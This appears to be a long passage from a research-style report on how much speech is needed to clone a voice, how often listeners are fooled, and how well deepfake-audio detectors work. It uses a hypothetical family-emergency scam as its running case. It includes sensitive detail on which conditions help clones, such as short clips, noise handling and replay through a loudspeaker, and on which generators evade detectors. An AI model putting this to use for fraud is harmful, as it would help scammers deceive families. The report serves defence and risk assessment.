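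Fine-tuning on minutes of speech can improve timbre too. Saygili and colleagues fine-tuned their model on one to five minutes of speech from each of four people. Average similarity rose to 0.77, from 0.65 for clones made from a short clip. The training took about two minutes on one graphics processor. More speech did not always help. For one speaker, 580 seconds gave a similarity of 0.68, while 78 seconds gave 0.72. The researchers suspect that at this scale the amount of training speech matters less than whether it comes from the same recording session as the test speech.

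These results suggest that deleting most of an archive would make it harder to copy how Dana talks but would do little to protect her timbre if even one ordinary sentence remained.

### Where "three seconds" and "85% match" come from

The popular claim that three seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice comes from the high ratings listeners gave VALL-E's clones of audiobook readers in 2023. Three seconds then became a common test length, used in *Voicebox*, and Kim and colleagues cite it in their introduction as the amount current systems need.

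Later tests show that VALL-E clones a voice better with more than three seconds of speech. Jiang and colleagues measured improvement up to ten seconds, and *Improving Language Model-Based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* reports that VALL-E needed six seconds to reach about the same similarity as a newer model did with three.

The successor system provides stronger evidence for the claim. *VALL-E 2* reports that, in a test with many accents, clones made from three-second clips matched or beat real recordings on similarity and speech quality. Ten-second clips raised similarity further. Three seconds is therefore a fair estimate for clean recordings of adults when software or strangers judge the clone. The VALL-E experiments did not test whether relatives would believe a clone, or whether the method works with a noisy clip or a child's voice.

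In 2023 the result was also weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do. Kim and colleagues list VALL-E and Voicebox among the systems whose developers restricted access because of the risk of misuse. That barrier no longer exists, since all 18 models that Jin and colleagues tested are open.

In 2023 McAfee, a company that sells security software, announced that its researchers had used three seconds of audio to make a clone with an 85% match to the original voice. A match percentage describes how alike two recordings are, and its meaning depends on the scale used. It is not the chance that a listener would be fooled.

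If the 85% was a similarity score of 0.85, it could describe an excellent clone or a mediocre one, depending on how similarity was measured. On the scale that Kim and colleagues used, 0.85 would be well above the 0.66 average for two genuine recordings of the same person. With one of the embedding models that Mikheev and colleagues used, it was roughly the score of the two weakest systems in the comparison. McAfee also benefits commercially when people worry about cloned voices, which is another reason to rely on the published experiments instead.

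### Recordings from kitchens instead of studios

Most of these experiments used clean recordings, but a smart speaker also picks up background noise such as a fan, a television or other people talking.

Jin and colleagues mixed ten kinds of everyday noise into the reference clips, including kitchen, car and cafeteria sounds. About half of the 18 models still produced the right words nearly as often as before, and the rest got worse to varying degrees. Many models also lost some of the fine acoustic detail of the speaker's voice. The researchers then mixed in a second person talking, at levels from 10 decibels quieter than the target speaker to 5 decibels louder. All the models performed worse, and the clones became less natural and less like the target as the second voice got louder.

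Even modest background noise can disrupt a model. Saygili and colleagues found that noise 12 decibels below the speech, or about one-sixteenth of its power, made their system skip 29% to 49% of the words. A television in the same room can easily be that loud.

Poor recordings may also raise the number of seconds a model needs. Giraldo and colleagues used clips of spontaneous speech that averaged 5.5 or 7.7 seconds. The longer clips raised similarity from 0.24 to 0.35 for the model F5-TTS and cut word errors from 49% to 21% for StyleTTS2. With Kumar and colleagues' clean studio recordings, going from six to eight seconds made almost no difference.

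Cleaning up the clip with software has mixed results. Giraldo and colleagues found that it made the output sound better but lowered similarity for F5-TTS from 0.35 to 0.28. The cleaning may have removed part of the voice. The score may also be higher when a clone reproduces the original recording conditions, in which case the voice itself may have suffered less than the drop in score implies. Mikheev and colleagues found that cleaning helped with noisy or amateur clips and was slightly harmful for studio ones.

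Noise does not reliably protect against cloning, because engineers can reduce its effect. Saygili and colleagues changed their system to use the reference clip only as an example of the voice, instead of continuing it, and added automatic checks on the output. In a test that included clips with echo, music and laptop-microphone sound, the share of skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7%. The Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS team had already trained a model to produce clean speech from poor recordings. An archive also contains many moments to choose from, some of which will be quiet.

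Researchers have also tried to prevent cloning by adding noise to recordings. Tools such as SafeSpeech make changes that people can hardly hear but that disrupt cloning models. Jin and colleagues found that SafeSpeech and a variant of it reduced cloning quality for most of the models, and that ordinary noise-removal software restored only part of the lost quality. This defence could help people who publish recordings, but it doesn't protect clips that a device has already stored unaltered. Cloning models may also get better at handling the added noise, as they have with ordinary noise.

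### Children's voices

None of the clip-length experiments reports separate results for children. The closest evidence comes from *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, in which Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology in Germany cloned children's voices to train speech-recognition software. Such software makes more mistakes with children than with adults, partly because privacy rules make recordings of children scarce.

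The team used two collections of English recordings, one of children aged 7 to 12 telling stories based on pictures and one of primary-school pupils talking to a science tutor. They picked 80 children from each collection and one clip per child, as close to four seconds as possible. They then used an open cloning system called OmniVoice to generate up to 200 new sentences in each child's voice.

They used this synthetic speech to train Whisper-small, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, and tested it on real children. The percentages are the share of words that the software got wrong:

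| Training speech | Picture stories | Science tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Cloned voices from the same collection | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Real recordings from the same collection | 8.8% | 14.6% |

For the picture stories, cloned voices gave about 30% of the improvement that real recordings gave. So the clones carried some useful information about how children speak, but they were a poor substitute for real recordings.

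Before any extra training, Whisper-small got 19.8% of the words wrong in recordings of real children telling picture stories, but only 7.7% in the cloned speech. Part of this gap arose because the team had removed fillers such as "um" from the scripts before generating the speech. The researchers also conclude that the cloned voices differ from real children's in prosody and in how they form sounds.

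The study did not measure whether a clone sounded like the particular child it copied. Speech that sounds generally childlike could help train recognition software without fooling that child's parents. It remains unknown how many seconds of a seven-year-old's speech would be enough to convince them.

Although children's voices are hard to clone today, a general-purpose model could use a four-second clip of a child to produce hundreds of intelligible sentences. A talking toy could record that much from a single remark. Goodarzi and colleagues recommend building speech models specifically for children's voices, which would probably also copy individual children more closely. A company that keeps children's recordings because their voices are hard to clone could still have them when cloning becomes easier.

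## How often listeners are fooled

Dana's father may mistake a clone's voice for hers, and he may also fail to notice that it is AI-generated. In tests with strangers, the typical listener mistook a clone for the person it copied about five times in six. Listeners who had to say whether a voice was AI-generated caught about six in ten of the same clones, and listeners in an experiment with cleaner recordings did little better than guessing.

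Those listeners were calm and had never met the speakers. A few experiments come closer to a real call, and they suggest that how often listeners are fooled depends heavily on whether they expect a fake. None measured how often parents believe a clone of their own child.

### Taking a clone for the person

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both kinds of mistake on the same voices. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' commercial service, using recordings of just two prompts per speaker. Clips in the study averaged 5.4 seconds, so the service probably had about ten seconds of speech per person.

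In the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. For the pairs of different people, they used speaker embeddings to match each voice with a similar one.

| Pair of clips | Median listener answered "same person" | Middle half of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% | 86% to 100% |
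| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% | 69% to 100% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% | 0% to 22% |

The last row shows that listeners did not simply say "same" to everything. They rarely mistook a stranger with a naturally similar voice for the speaker, but they usually accepted a clone. Some listeners still heard flaws in the clones, since 59% accepted every genuine pair but only 27% accepted every pair that included a clone.

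Dana's father would face a different task. He would have no genuine clip for comparison, only his memory of her voice, which is much richer than one sentence from a stranger.

### Telling a clone from human speech

Another 300 listeners in the same study heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They knew that some clips were fake and had heard two examples of each kind. They still judged 39% of the cloned clips to be real and 33% of the real clips to be fake.

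With error rates like these, a feeling that a voice sounds wrong is weak evidence. It changes the odds of a fake by the ratio of two shares:

$$\frac{P(\text{sounds fake} \mid \text{clone})}{P(\text{sounds fake} \mid \text{real})} = \frac{0.608}{0.326} \approx 1.9$$

Suppose one in every 1,000 calls that seem to come from Dana is a clone. If her father judges voices as well as these listeners did, a call that sounds fake to him has about a 1.9 in 1,000 chance of being a clone. He would need another way to check, such as calling her back.

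Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether voice clones sound more human than real people. Earlier research had found that viewers judged AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real ones. Lavan's team cloned 40 speakers with the same commercial service and played the clones to British listeners alongside real recordings. On average, the clones sounded about as human as the people. Listeners rated a few clones higher than the person they copied, but the team tested only one short clip of each.

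*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest test, an online game run at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute. Its 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements on clips from 138 speech systems and real people. The game repeated one from 2021 that had 472 players and 13 older systems.

| Test | Fakes that listeners called human | Real speech that listeners called human |
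|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real speech only | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 70% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 27% | 73% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 29% | 64% |

The two studies that used the same cloning service got very different results, probably in large part because they prepared the recordings differently. Lavan's team gave the service about four minutes of speech per person. Every clip was a sentence read aloud, and the team removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the real and the cloned clips. This left listeners with fewer of the features that distinguish human speech from synthetic speech.

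A follow-up by Barrington's team found a similar pattern. They played 25 new clips to 30 people, whose median accuracy was 57% on scripted speech, 77% on unscripted speech and 83% on clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the experiment was too small to separate the effect of length from the effect of scripting.

Players in the 2026 game caught 71% of fakes on average, but the rate varied widely between systems. They caught 77% of the fakes from flow-matching models, but only 66% of those from audio language models, which include VALL-E. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to catch, at 61%, almost the same rate as Barrington's listeners achieved with a commercial service. The average also depends on the game's design, which showed players the more deceptive systems more often. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) likewise found that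 listeners rated ElevenLabs clones about as highly as human speech and rated two open models lower.

Müller and Choong ran a software detector on the same clips. It was right 94.5% of the time overall, far more often than the players. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on clips from audio language models and 84.7% on clips from diffusion models. They had trained it on public and internal data, and they warn that such detectors often fail on systems that were not in their training data.

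### Growing distrust of real speech

Between 2021 and 2026, players' accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people can still hear the flaws in fakes as well as they used to, but have become more suspicious of everything they hear.

That explanation is probably incomplete. A listener who only becomes more suspicious will call more real clips fake, but will also catch more fakes. Psychologists separate suspicion from the ability to tell two things apart with a measure called $d'$:

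$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of fakes that listeners call fake, and $F$ is the share of real clips they call fake. The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A $d'$ of zero means listeners cannot tell fakes from real clips.

$d'$ fell from 1.21 (0.61 + 0.60) in the 2021 game to 0.92 (0.56 + 0.36) in 2026. If players had kept their 2021 ability and only grown more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes in 2026, but they caught 71%. This suggests that they became more suspicious and also found the newer fakes harder to tell from real speech, though the calculation is approximate because it pools all the players. Lavan's team calculated $d'$ for each listener, and the averages for clones were only 0.10 and 0.13.

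Some of the extra suspicion may come from the mix of clips rather than from a change in public attitudes. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings in two experiments on the same day in October 2024. Listeners who heard them alongside generic AI voices called 81% of the recordings human, compared with 62% for listeners who heard them alongside more realistic clones. Better fakes can therefore make listeners doubt real recordings even when no time has passed, and the 2026 game had better fakes than the 2021 one. The real clips in the 2026 game also came from three collections, two of which did not exist in 2021.

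There is little sign that people have become much worse at judging the same fakes. A rough comparison is possible because a public quiz from Lancaster University still uses fakes from the 2019 collection that supplied the 2021 game. Lancaster's *Speech editions* (2026) reports 1,681 scored responses by July 2026, averaging 69.8% correct, compared with 72.8% in the 2021 game. Feedback may explain part of that small gap. Müller's players saw the right answer after every clip, and in 2026 they improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, while Lancaster's quiz shows only a total at the end.

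Doubting real voices also causes harm. Müller and Choong worry about recordings as evidence in court and in journalism. A parent could also hang up on a child who really has crashed the car.

### When nobody mentions a fake

Unlike players of a detection game, most people answering the phone don't expect a fake voice. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, used a cover story to test listeners who weren't expecting a fake. They told 31 people in the Czech Republic that the study was about how easy voice messages are to use. In a game over WhatsApp, a narrator sent participants five voice messages, each with three claims about a country, and they replied with the claim they thought was false. One of the five messages used a fake version of the narrator's voice.

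Twelve people who work with deepfakes rated the fake's quality only 3 out of 5. None of the participants reacted to it during the conversation, even though the researchers had asked them to report anything odd. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 mentioned poorer sound quality, but only one described anything that pointed to a fake. When the researchers told participants that one message was fake, 84% identified it.

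Detection among the same people, with the same recording, rose from almost zero to 84% because someone told them what to listen for. The group was small and mostly young, and many worked in IT. With 31 people, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The participants were taking a quiz about India and had little reason to care who was speaking, whereas a father asked for bail money might be more alert.

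Still, the experiment suggests that people who doubt a third of real clips when they are listening for fakes in a game may not doubt a voice at all when they are thinking about what it says.

Short training on audible cues seems to help only a little. Sun and colleagues conclude from their survey that it reduces uncertainty but leaves a large gap. Listeners often choose unreliable cues. In Barrington's experiment, many mentioned background noise, which made no measurable difference to their accuracy, and the worst performers often cited breathing.

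### Relatives and friends

Lavan and colleagues expect people to be harder to fool with a voice they know well. Dana's father has heard her tired, bored and angry, so he has a detailed idea of how she can sound. He might also notice, as a stranger would not, that the clone never hesitates before the last word the way she does. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, support part of Lavan and colleagues' argument with evidence that the brain represents familiar voices more distinctly.

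The direct evidence is encouraging but limited. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* compared how 47 people rated recordings and clones of themselves and a friend with how 47 strangers rated the same clips. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings for qualities such as trustworthiness. Friends rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, and gave higher ratings to clones that more closely resembled the person. So friends heard differences that strangers missed or even liked. But the participants were rating their impressions, not trying to decide whether a call was genuine.

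Malinka and colleagues describe research on faked political speeches in which people were also better at spotting fakes when they knew the speaker's voice or the subject. But knowing a politician's voice is different from knowing a daughter's, and the people in that research were listening for fakes.

Familiarity could also work against the father. If the phone shows Dana's name and the voice is roughly hers, he has little reason to doubt that it is Dana or to listen closely. He could easily attribute a slight oddity to a cold or a bad line.

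*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to that situation. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair agreed to have their voice cloned, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination of familiar voice and trusted number "highly persuasive" in getting people to go along with the request. Both groups thought it would work especially well with a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they could think of was a secret codeword.

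Seven calls are too few to give a reliable success rate. The trusted number also makes it hard to tell how much the voice contributed. *Users really do answer telephone scams* (2019) reports an earlier experiment in which a faked caller ID significantly affected whether people gave away their Social Security number, even though the calls didn't clone the voice of anyone they knew. An experiment that varied the voice and the number separately would show whether a familiar voice adds much to a familiar caller ID.

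### Fear, short calls and phone lines

None of these experiments tested clones that cry or shout. The closest evidence comes from urgent speech and hoarse voices, and it is mixed.

For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the opening lines of four scam calls, such as a fake bank warning. Two men and two AI voices delivered each script in a calm and an urgent tone. The 22 listeners got 37.5% of the answers right, but they were fooled less often than that score suggests, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Listeners took emotion, pauses and "um" as signs of a human, although the researchers had written the pauses and "ums" into the scripts for the AI voices too.

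The most common answer was "human" for all four urgent AI clips, but for only two of the four calm ones. A clone that sounds frightened might therefore get less scrutiny, though this rests on eight AI clips and 22 people, and the clips used generic voices, not clones of particular people. Awareness training made little difference. The nine or so listeners who had taken part in a cybersecurity programme got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group.

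Strained voices seem harder to clone. In an experiment described in the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices*, listeners struggled to spot clones of healthy voices but did better with clones of people with dysphonia, a disorder that makes the voice hoarse. The software had apparently smoothed out the roughness. The experiment used about a minute of speech from each of 12 speakers and had more than 60 listeners, according to the Society's *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?* A sobbing voice is also rough and irregular, so it might be hard to clone too. Equally, listeners might not know exactly how a relative sounds in a panic, and so would have less to compare the clone with.

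Fear also affects the listener. Bhatti's team notes that people under time pressure tend to make quick judgements, and that in earlier research people went along with scam calls even after they became suspicious. In the survey experiment *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, adults heard or read AI-generated scam calls. Up to 36% said they would or might comply when the story involved a relative in distress, compared with 16.5% across all five types of scam. Participants were imagining the call without time pressure, so the rates for real calls could be higher or lower.

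A cloned voice is harder to detect in a short call. Barrington's listeners were better at spotting AI when the clips were longer, and the researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. A fake emergency call may contain only a sentence or two in the relative's cloned voice before someone else takes over.

It is not yet clear how a phone line affects people's ability to detect a clone. Phone audio could hide the artefacts that give a clone away, but it could also hide the details people use to recognise a relative's voice. Lancaster's quiz should help, because it includes fakes at phone, internet and studio quality, but the university has not yet published results by line quality. AIP Publishing describes experiments in which listeners found clones easier to understand than human voices, even through a filter that imitates the degraded sound of a cochlear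 implant. This suggests that a clone could remain clear over a line that would garble a real person's voice.

Many of these scams target grandparents, but the evidence on whether older listeners are fooled more often is mixed. Barrington's listeners were aged 18 to 77, and age made no measurable difference. Müller and Choong also found no trend, but their age comparison stopped at 49. Lavan and colleagues cite research in which older adults were less able than younger adults to recognise AI-generated speech and found it more natural.

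### Convincing to whom

Clones made from two short recordings passed as the original speaker about 83% of the time when listeners were comparing voices. The same clones passed as human 39% of the time when listeners were looking for AI. Neither figure shows how likely a relative is to believe a call made with a cloned voice, because how convincing a clone is depends on the listener and the setting.

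Malinka's participants missed a fake of only fair quality when they were not expecting one, so a clone may not have to be as good to fool an unsuspecting listener as to convince the attentive raters in the clip-length experiments. A short or noisy recording could be enough to make one. A father who knows Dana's habits and has time to listen might be fooled only by a much better copy, perhaps one made from minutes of her conversation. A company cannot know which of these listeners a scammer would reach, so it should not treat a clip as safe to store just because raters would find the resulting clone unconvincing.

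## How well detectors catch cloned speech

Software on a phone may catch a cloned voice that the listener misses. The best commercial detectors now make fewer than one error in 100 on clean recordings, but they do much worse on audio from phone calls, loudspeakers and social media. Cloned calls are presumably rare, so even if an excellent detector checked every call, most of its alarms would be false.

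### How a detector works

Most current detectors attach a small classifier to a large speech model. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Engineers start with a model pretrained on real speech. A popular one, XLS-R, learned from 436,000 hours of recordings in many languages without transcripts, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*. The model turns a clip into lists of numbers that describe its sound from moment to moment.
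2. They train the classifier on clips labelled real or fake, so that it learns which patterns in those numbers go with fakes.
3. For a new clip, the classifier produces one number for "fake" and one for "real", and software combines them into a score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the detector flags the clip.

Microsoft researchers describe a typical scoring rule. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, take half the difference between the two outputs:

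$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(l_{\text{fake}} - l_{\text{real}})$$

If a clip gets 3 for "fake" and −1 for "real", its score is 2. To get a false alarm rate of 1%, an engineer could score 1,000 genuine recordings and set the threshold so that only ten of them score above it.

Pretraining helps because real speech is plentiful and labelled fakes are not, but detectors can work without it. One of Microsoft's detectors has 3.6 million parameters and works directly from a chart of the sound's energy, while the two that use a pretrained model have about 317 million.

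A threshold that suits one kind of audio may not suit another. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 detectors on 14 collections of real and fake speech. One detector, XLSR-Mamba, had an average equal error rate of 14.2% when each collection had its own best threshold. With a single threshold for all 14 collections, the rate was 20.1%. A detector on a phone has to use one threshold for all callers, and nobody can tune it afterwards to the calls that turned out to be fake.

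### Why unfamiliar audio causes errors

King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, identifies two fundamental problems with detectors. They have trouble catching fakes from a kind of generator that is new to them, and every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

Both problems arise because a classifier learns whatever separates the real clips from the fake ones in its training data, including accidental patterns from how the clips were collected. Delgado and colleagues point out that detectors nearly solved the older public tests by using features unrelated to faking, so they removed silences from their own data to make such shortcuts harder.

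**New generators.** In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) trained a detector on one collection of recordings. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.02% on that collection's test set and 65% on a different collection, which is worse than guessing.

More data of the same kind does little to fix this. When Huang's team kept the amount of training data fixed, detectors did better when the fakes came from more generators. Detectors trained on a balanced 3% of the available data even outperformed those trained on all of it. So a detector company has to keep collecting fakes from new systems, which it can only do after those systems exist.

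Generators also leave different traces. Researchers at UncovAI, which sells detectors, found that a detector built on speech-recognition software was weak against fakes from language-model systems. Another detector handled those well but did worse on fakes from flow-matching systems.

Phone networks and calling apps compress speech, and many apps also suppress background noise. Both can hide the traces of a fake. They can also leave traces in real speech, and according to *AUDDT* (2025), a sensitive detector may then mistake a cleaned-up human voice for a fake. When Dowerah and colleagues added simulated room echo to test clips, the equal error rates (EERs) of three leading open detectors rose by half.

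In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent speech through several platforms, including Zoom, so that detectors could learn from such audio. This produced about 600 hours of recordings, with matched versions from before and after transmission.

If someone plays fake speech through a loudspeaker and a phone picks it up, the recording gains the sound of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, and can lose much of what a detector relies on.

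**Other languages.** A detector trained on English may treat features of another language as signs of faking. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector that had an equal error rate of 0.29% in English, the language of its training data, and 27% to 36% in seven other European languages. Selvarajan's team works for Neural Defend, which sells ARCAS 290M. In the same test, ARCAS 290M flagged 22% of real Polish recordings as fake, so it could give Polish speakers false warnings about genuine calls.

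### Results in the laboratory

Researchers often test detectors on ASVspoof 5, the fifth in a series of public contests. Its main test has 680,774 clips based on audiobook recordings. The fakes come from 16 methods absent from the contest's training data, and many clips have passed through codecs or phone connections.

The contest's baseline detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 29.12%. The best entry among teams that could use outside training data reached 2.59%. Selvarajan and colleagues report 0.14% for Neural Defend's detector and cite 0.38% to 0.79% for four other commercial products on the Speech DF Arena leaderboard. Reality Defender's commercial system did worse, with an EER of 5.5% in the original contest.

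These numbers are second-hand and come from a company with a product to sell, but the leaderboard's organisers document the field's rapid progress. In 2025, Dowerah and colleagues reported EERs on this test of 9.92% for a detector from Whispeak and 16.29% for one from Resemble AI. Newer versions from the two companies now score 0.71% and 0.45%, respectively. Part of the improvement may come from training on the test clips or similar material, since the clips and their labels are public.

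Average results across all 14 collections on the leaderboard have improved too. The best commercial system in the 2025 paper averaged 3.05%, and the best open one averaged 13.84%. Modulate (2026), another detector company, says its product led in August 2026 with 1.10%.

A test with private labels is harder to prepare for. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, built one because detector companies all advertise accuracy of about 99% on test sets they control. Its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* (2026) explains that these figures cannot be compared, since each seller also chooses its own threshold. Podonos publishes 4,524 English clips, half of them real, but keeps the labels private and requires every detector to use its normal threshold.

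Neural Defend led the benchmark in October 2026, with three errors. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, calculate that at least two of these were real clips that the detector flagged as fake. A headline on Podonos's own site confirms that Neural Defend was 99.93% accurate and that the benchmark covered 28 systems. Thirteen of the 28 were at least 95% accurate, whereas only two systems had passed 95% in May.

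Commercial products still differ widely. In the June 2026 table of Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Corsound AI flagged only 1.0% of real clips as fake but missed 23.1% of fakes, while Reality Defender missed 3.6% of fakes but flagged 53.7% of real clips. Nine free, downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63% in a test where guessing gives 50%, and one of them labeled every clip fake. But in October a free, downloadable model reached 95.8%.

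Some detectors may have an advantage even though the labels are private. The real half of the test comes from three well-known public collections of read speech, which detector companies may well have used for training. The test would be easier for a detector trained on those voices and microphones as examples of real speech. The test also contains only short English clips. Podonos has released versions that simulate phone lines but has not yet published results for them.

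### Results on audio from the real world

Neural Defend ran one version of its detector, with one threshold, on ten public tests. This makes it possible to see what changes when only the audio is different:

| Test audio | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 99.94% | 0.16% |
| EchoFake, direct recordings | 99.84% | 0.06% |
| EchoFake, replayed through a loudspeaker | 57.6% | 0.6% |
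| ML-ITW, social media | 78.8% | 4.3% |

EchoFake contains clones from 11 recent systems. The same detector caught nearly every fake before the clips were replayed but little more than half afterward, even though the cloned voices had not changed. Selvarajan and colleagues also cite the EchoFake researchers' finding that detectors not trained on replayed audio had EERs of 38% to 56%.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested eleven research detectors on ML-ITW, a collection of real and fake clips of 180 public figures from seven platforms and in 14 languages. The detectors' equal error rates (EERs) ranged from 40% to 50%. One of them had an EER of 0.15% on a 2019 laboratory test, 7.25% on English clips from the internet and 49.4% on ML-ITW. Training the same design on other data lowered its EER to 27.65% at best. Neural Defend reports 11.05% for its own product.

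The share of fakes that Neural Defend's detector caught ranged from 97% in Spanish to 23% in Russian. The Russian figure comes from only 44 fakes and does not show that Russian fakes are especially hard to detect. One of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested had an EER of 9% in Russian, its second-best result in any language, and 54% in Ukrainian. Another did extremely well in Hebrew and much worse than guessing in French. Each detector seems to do badly in different languages, and users would not know whether theirs was one of them until someone tested it.

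Some of the apparent errors on ML-ITW may come from mislabeled clips. Li's team counted a clip as fake if the post said that AI had made it, or if the words clearly did not fit the speaker. They left out doubtful cases, but a few skilled impressions or spliced real recordings could still be labeled fake. Neural Defend's detector was very sure that most of the fakes it missed were real, which could mean that it has a blind spot or that some of the labels are wrong.

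Detectors also did poorly in older tests on real-world fakes. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024. Open detectors scored about half as high on it as on earlier tests, and the best of eight commercial audio detectors was right 89% of the time, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. Commercial detectors have improved greatly since then, so the collection is now mainly useful as a record of how much worse detectors did on real-world fakes than on earlier tests.

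### How much depends on the cloning system

A scammer can choose which cloning software to use, so an average over many systems may overstate how useful detectors would be. To test this, Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors, without further training, on the 18 open cloning models from their study of clip length. For each model, they mixed 300 real recordings with 300 clones. A third of the clones were ordinary sentences, and the rest were lines from scam robocalls.

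| Cloning model | Median EER of nine detectors |
|---|---|
| OZSpeech | 0.67% |
| XTTS-v2 | 5.00% |
| F5-TTS | 12.33% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 34.00% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 41.33% |

A typical detector made two errors in 300 on OZSpeech clones but did only a little better than guessing on Qwen3-TTS clones. Performance also varied among detectors, and the middle half had equal error rates between 29% and 46% on Qwen3-TTS.

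Most of the nine were research detectors, the kind that also failed on the Podonos test, so a good commercial product would probably do better. But the result shows how quickly a new generator can make older detectors nearly useless. A company may still hold a recording after the detectors that catch today's clones have stopped working on newer ones, so it cannot justify keeping Dana's voice for five years by pointing out that software can currently recognise a fake.

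### Phone calls and children's voices

Delgado's team ran the experiment most relevant to Dana's father, in which they staged phone calls to a bank. Eighty participants in several countries played customers and fraudsters, improvising around scripts and using ten speech tools to make the fakes. Some fed the fake speech directly into the call, and others played it through a loudspeaker. The researchers kept these calls out of the training data.

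With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the detector judged best overall caught 88.2% of the fakes that went directly into the call and 76.3% of those from a loudspeaker. These figures are averages over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech.

Realistic training data mattered more than the size of the detector. Microsoft's small detector, trained on fakes that had passed through real phone calls, caught more fakes than detectors about 90 times its size trained only on the usual datasets. This is encouraging because recordings of fakes sent through phone calls are cheap to produce, and a small detector could run on a phone.

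Unlike in the staged calls, the clone in a family emergency call may cry or whisper, or speak for only a few seconds before an accomplice with a real voice takes over. Detectors that judge a whole recording at once are bad at finding a short fake in the middle of real speech. In one test of edited recordings, Neural Defend's detector caught 99.97% of clips that were entirely fake, 65% of those that were a quarter to a half fake, and 4% of those that were less than a tenth fake.

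Checking a call in short pieces would help with this, but each piece adds another chance of a false alarm, so the error rate for a whole call differs from the rate for one piece. At 0.1% per five-second piece, a five-minute call would have about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a bad line affects the whole call, so the real figure would be lower.

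There seem to be no published tests of detectors on real scam calls to families or on clones of children's voices. *SCDF* (2025) compares detectors across speaker groups and five languages. Among adults, detection generally got worse with age and was worst for speakers over 70.

The differences that Goodarzi and colleagues found between cloned and real children's voices might make the fakes easier to catch, but a detector trained mostly on adults might also treat a real child's voice as suspicious. Testing this would require recordings of real children, which are scarce. Dowerah and colleagues call children's speech from smart devices highly sensitive and note that researchers have done little work on hiding the identity of the children in it.

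### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. This rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one. The chance that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{clone} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of calls that use a clone, $r$ is the share of clones that the detector catches, and $f$ is its false alarm rate. Out of a million calls, 100 would be clones:

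| Detector | Clones caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 94%, false alarm rate 1% | 94 | 9,999 | about 1 in 100 |
| Catches 76%, false alarm rate 1% (Microsoft, loudspeaker) | 76 | 9,999 | about 1 in 130 |
| Catches 100%, false alarm rate 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

The last row roughly matches the result of the Podonos test's leader on clean clips. But three errors are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, about one alarm in 40 would be correct.

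A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would give someone who gets ten calls a day about 36 false warnings a year. A cloned call would come about once every three years, and by then most people would have learned to ignore the warning or turned it off. A 0.1% rate would produce about four false warnings a year, which people might put up with.

Detectors are more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If Dana's father ran one only when a caller urgently asked for money, and one in 100 of those calls used a clone, about half the alarms from the detector in the first row would be correct. An alarm multiplies the odds of a clone by 94, whereas a listener's feeling that a voice sounds fake multiplied them by about 1.9 in Barrington's experiment.

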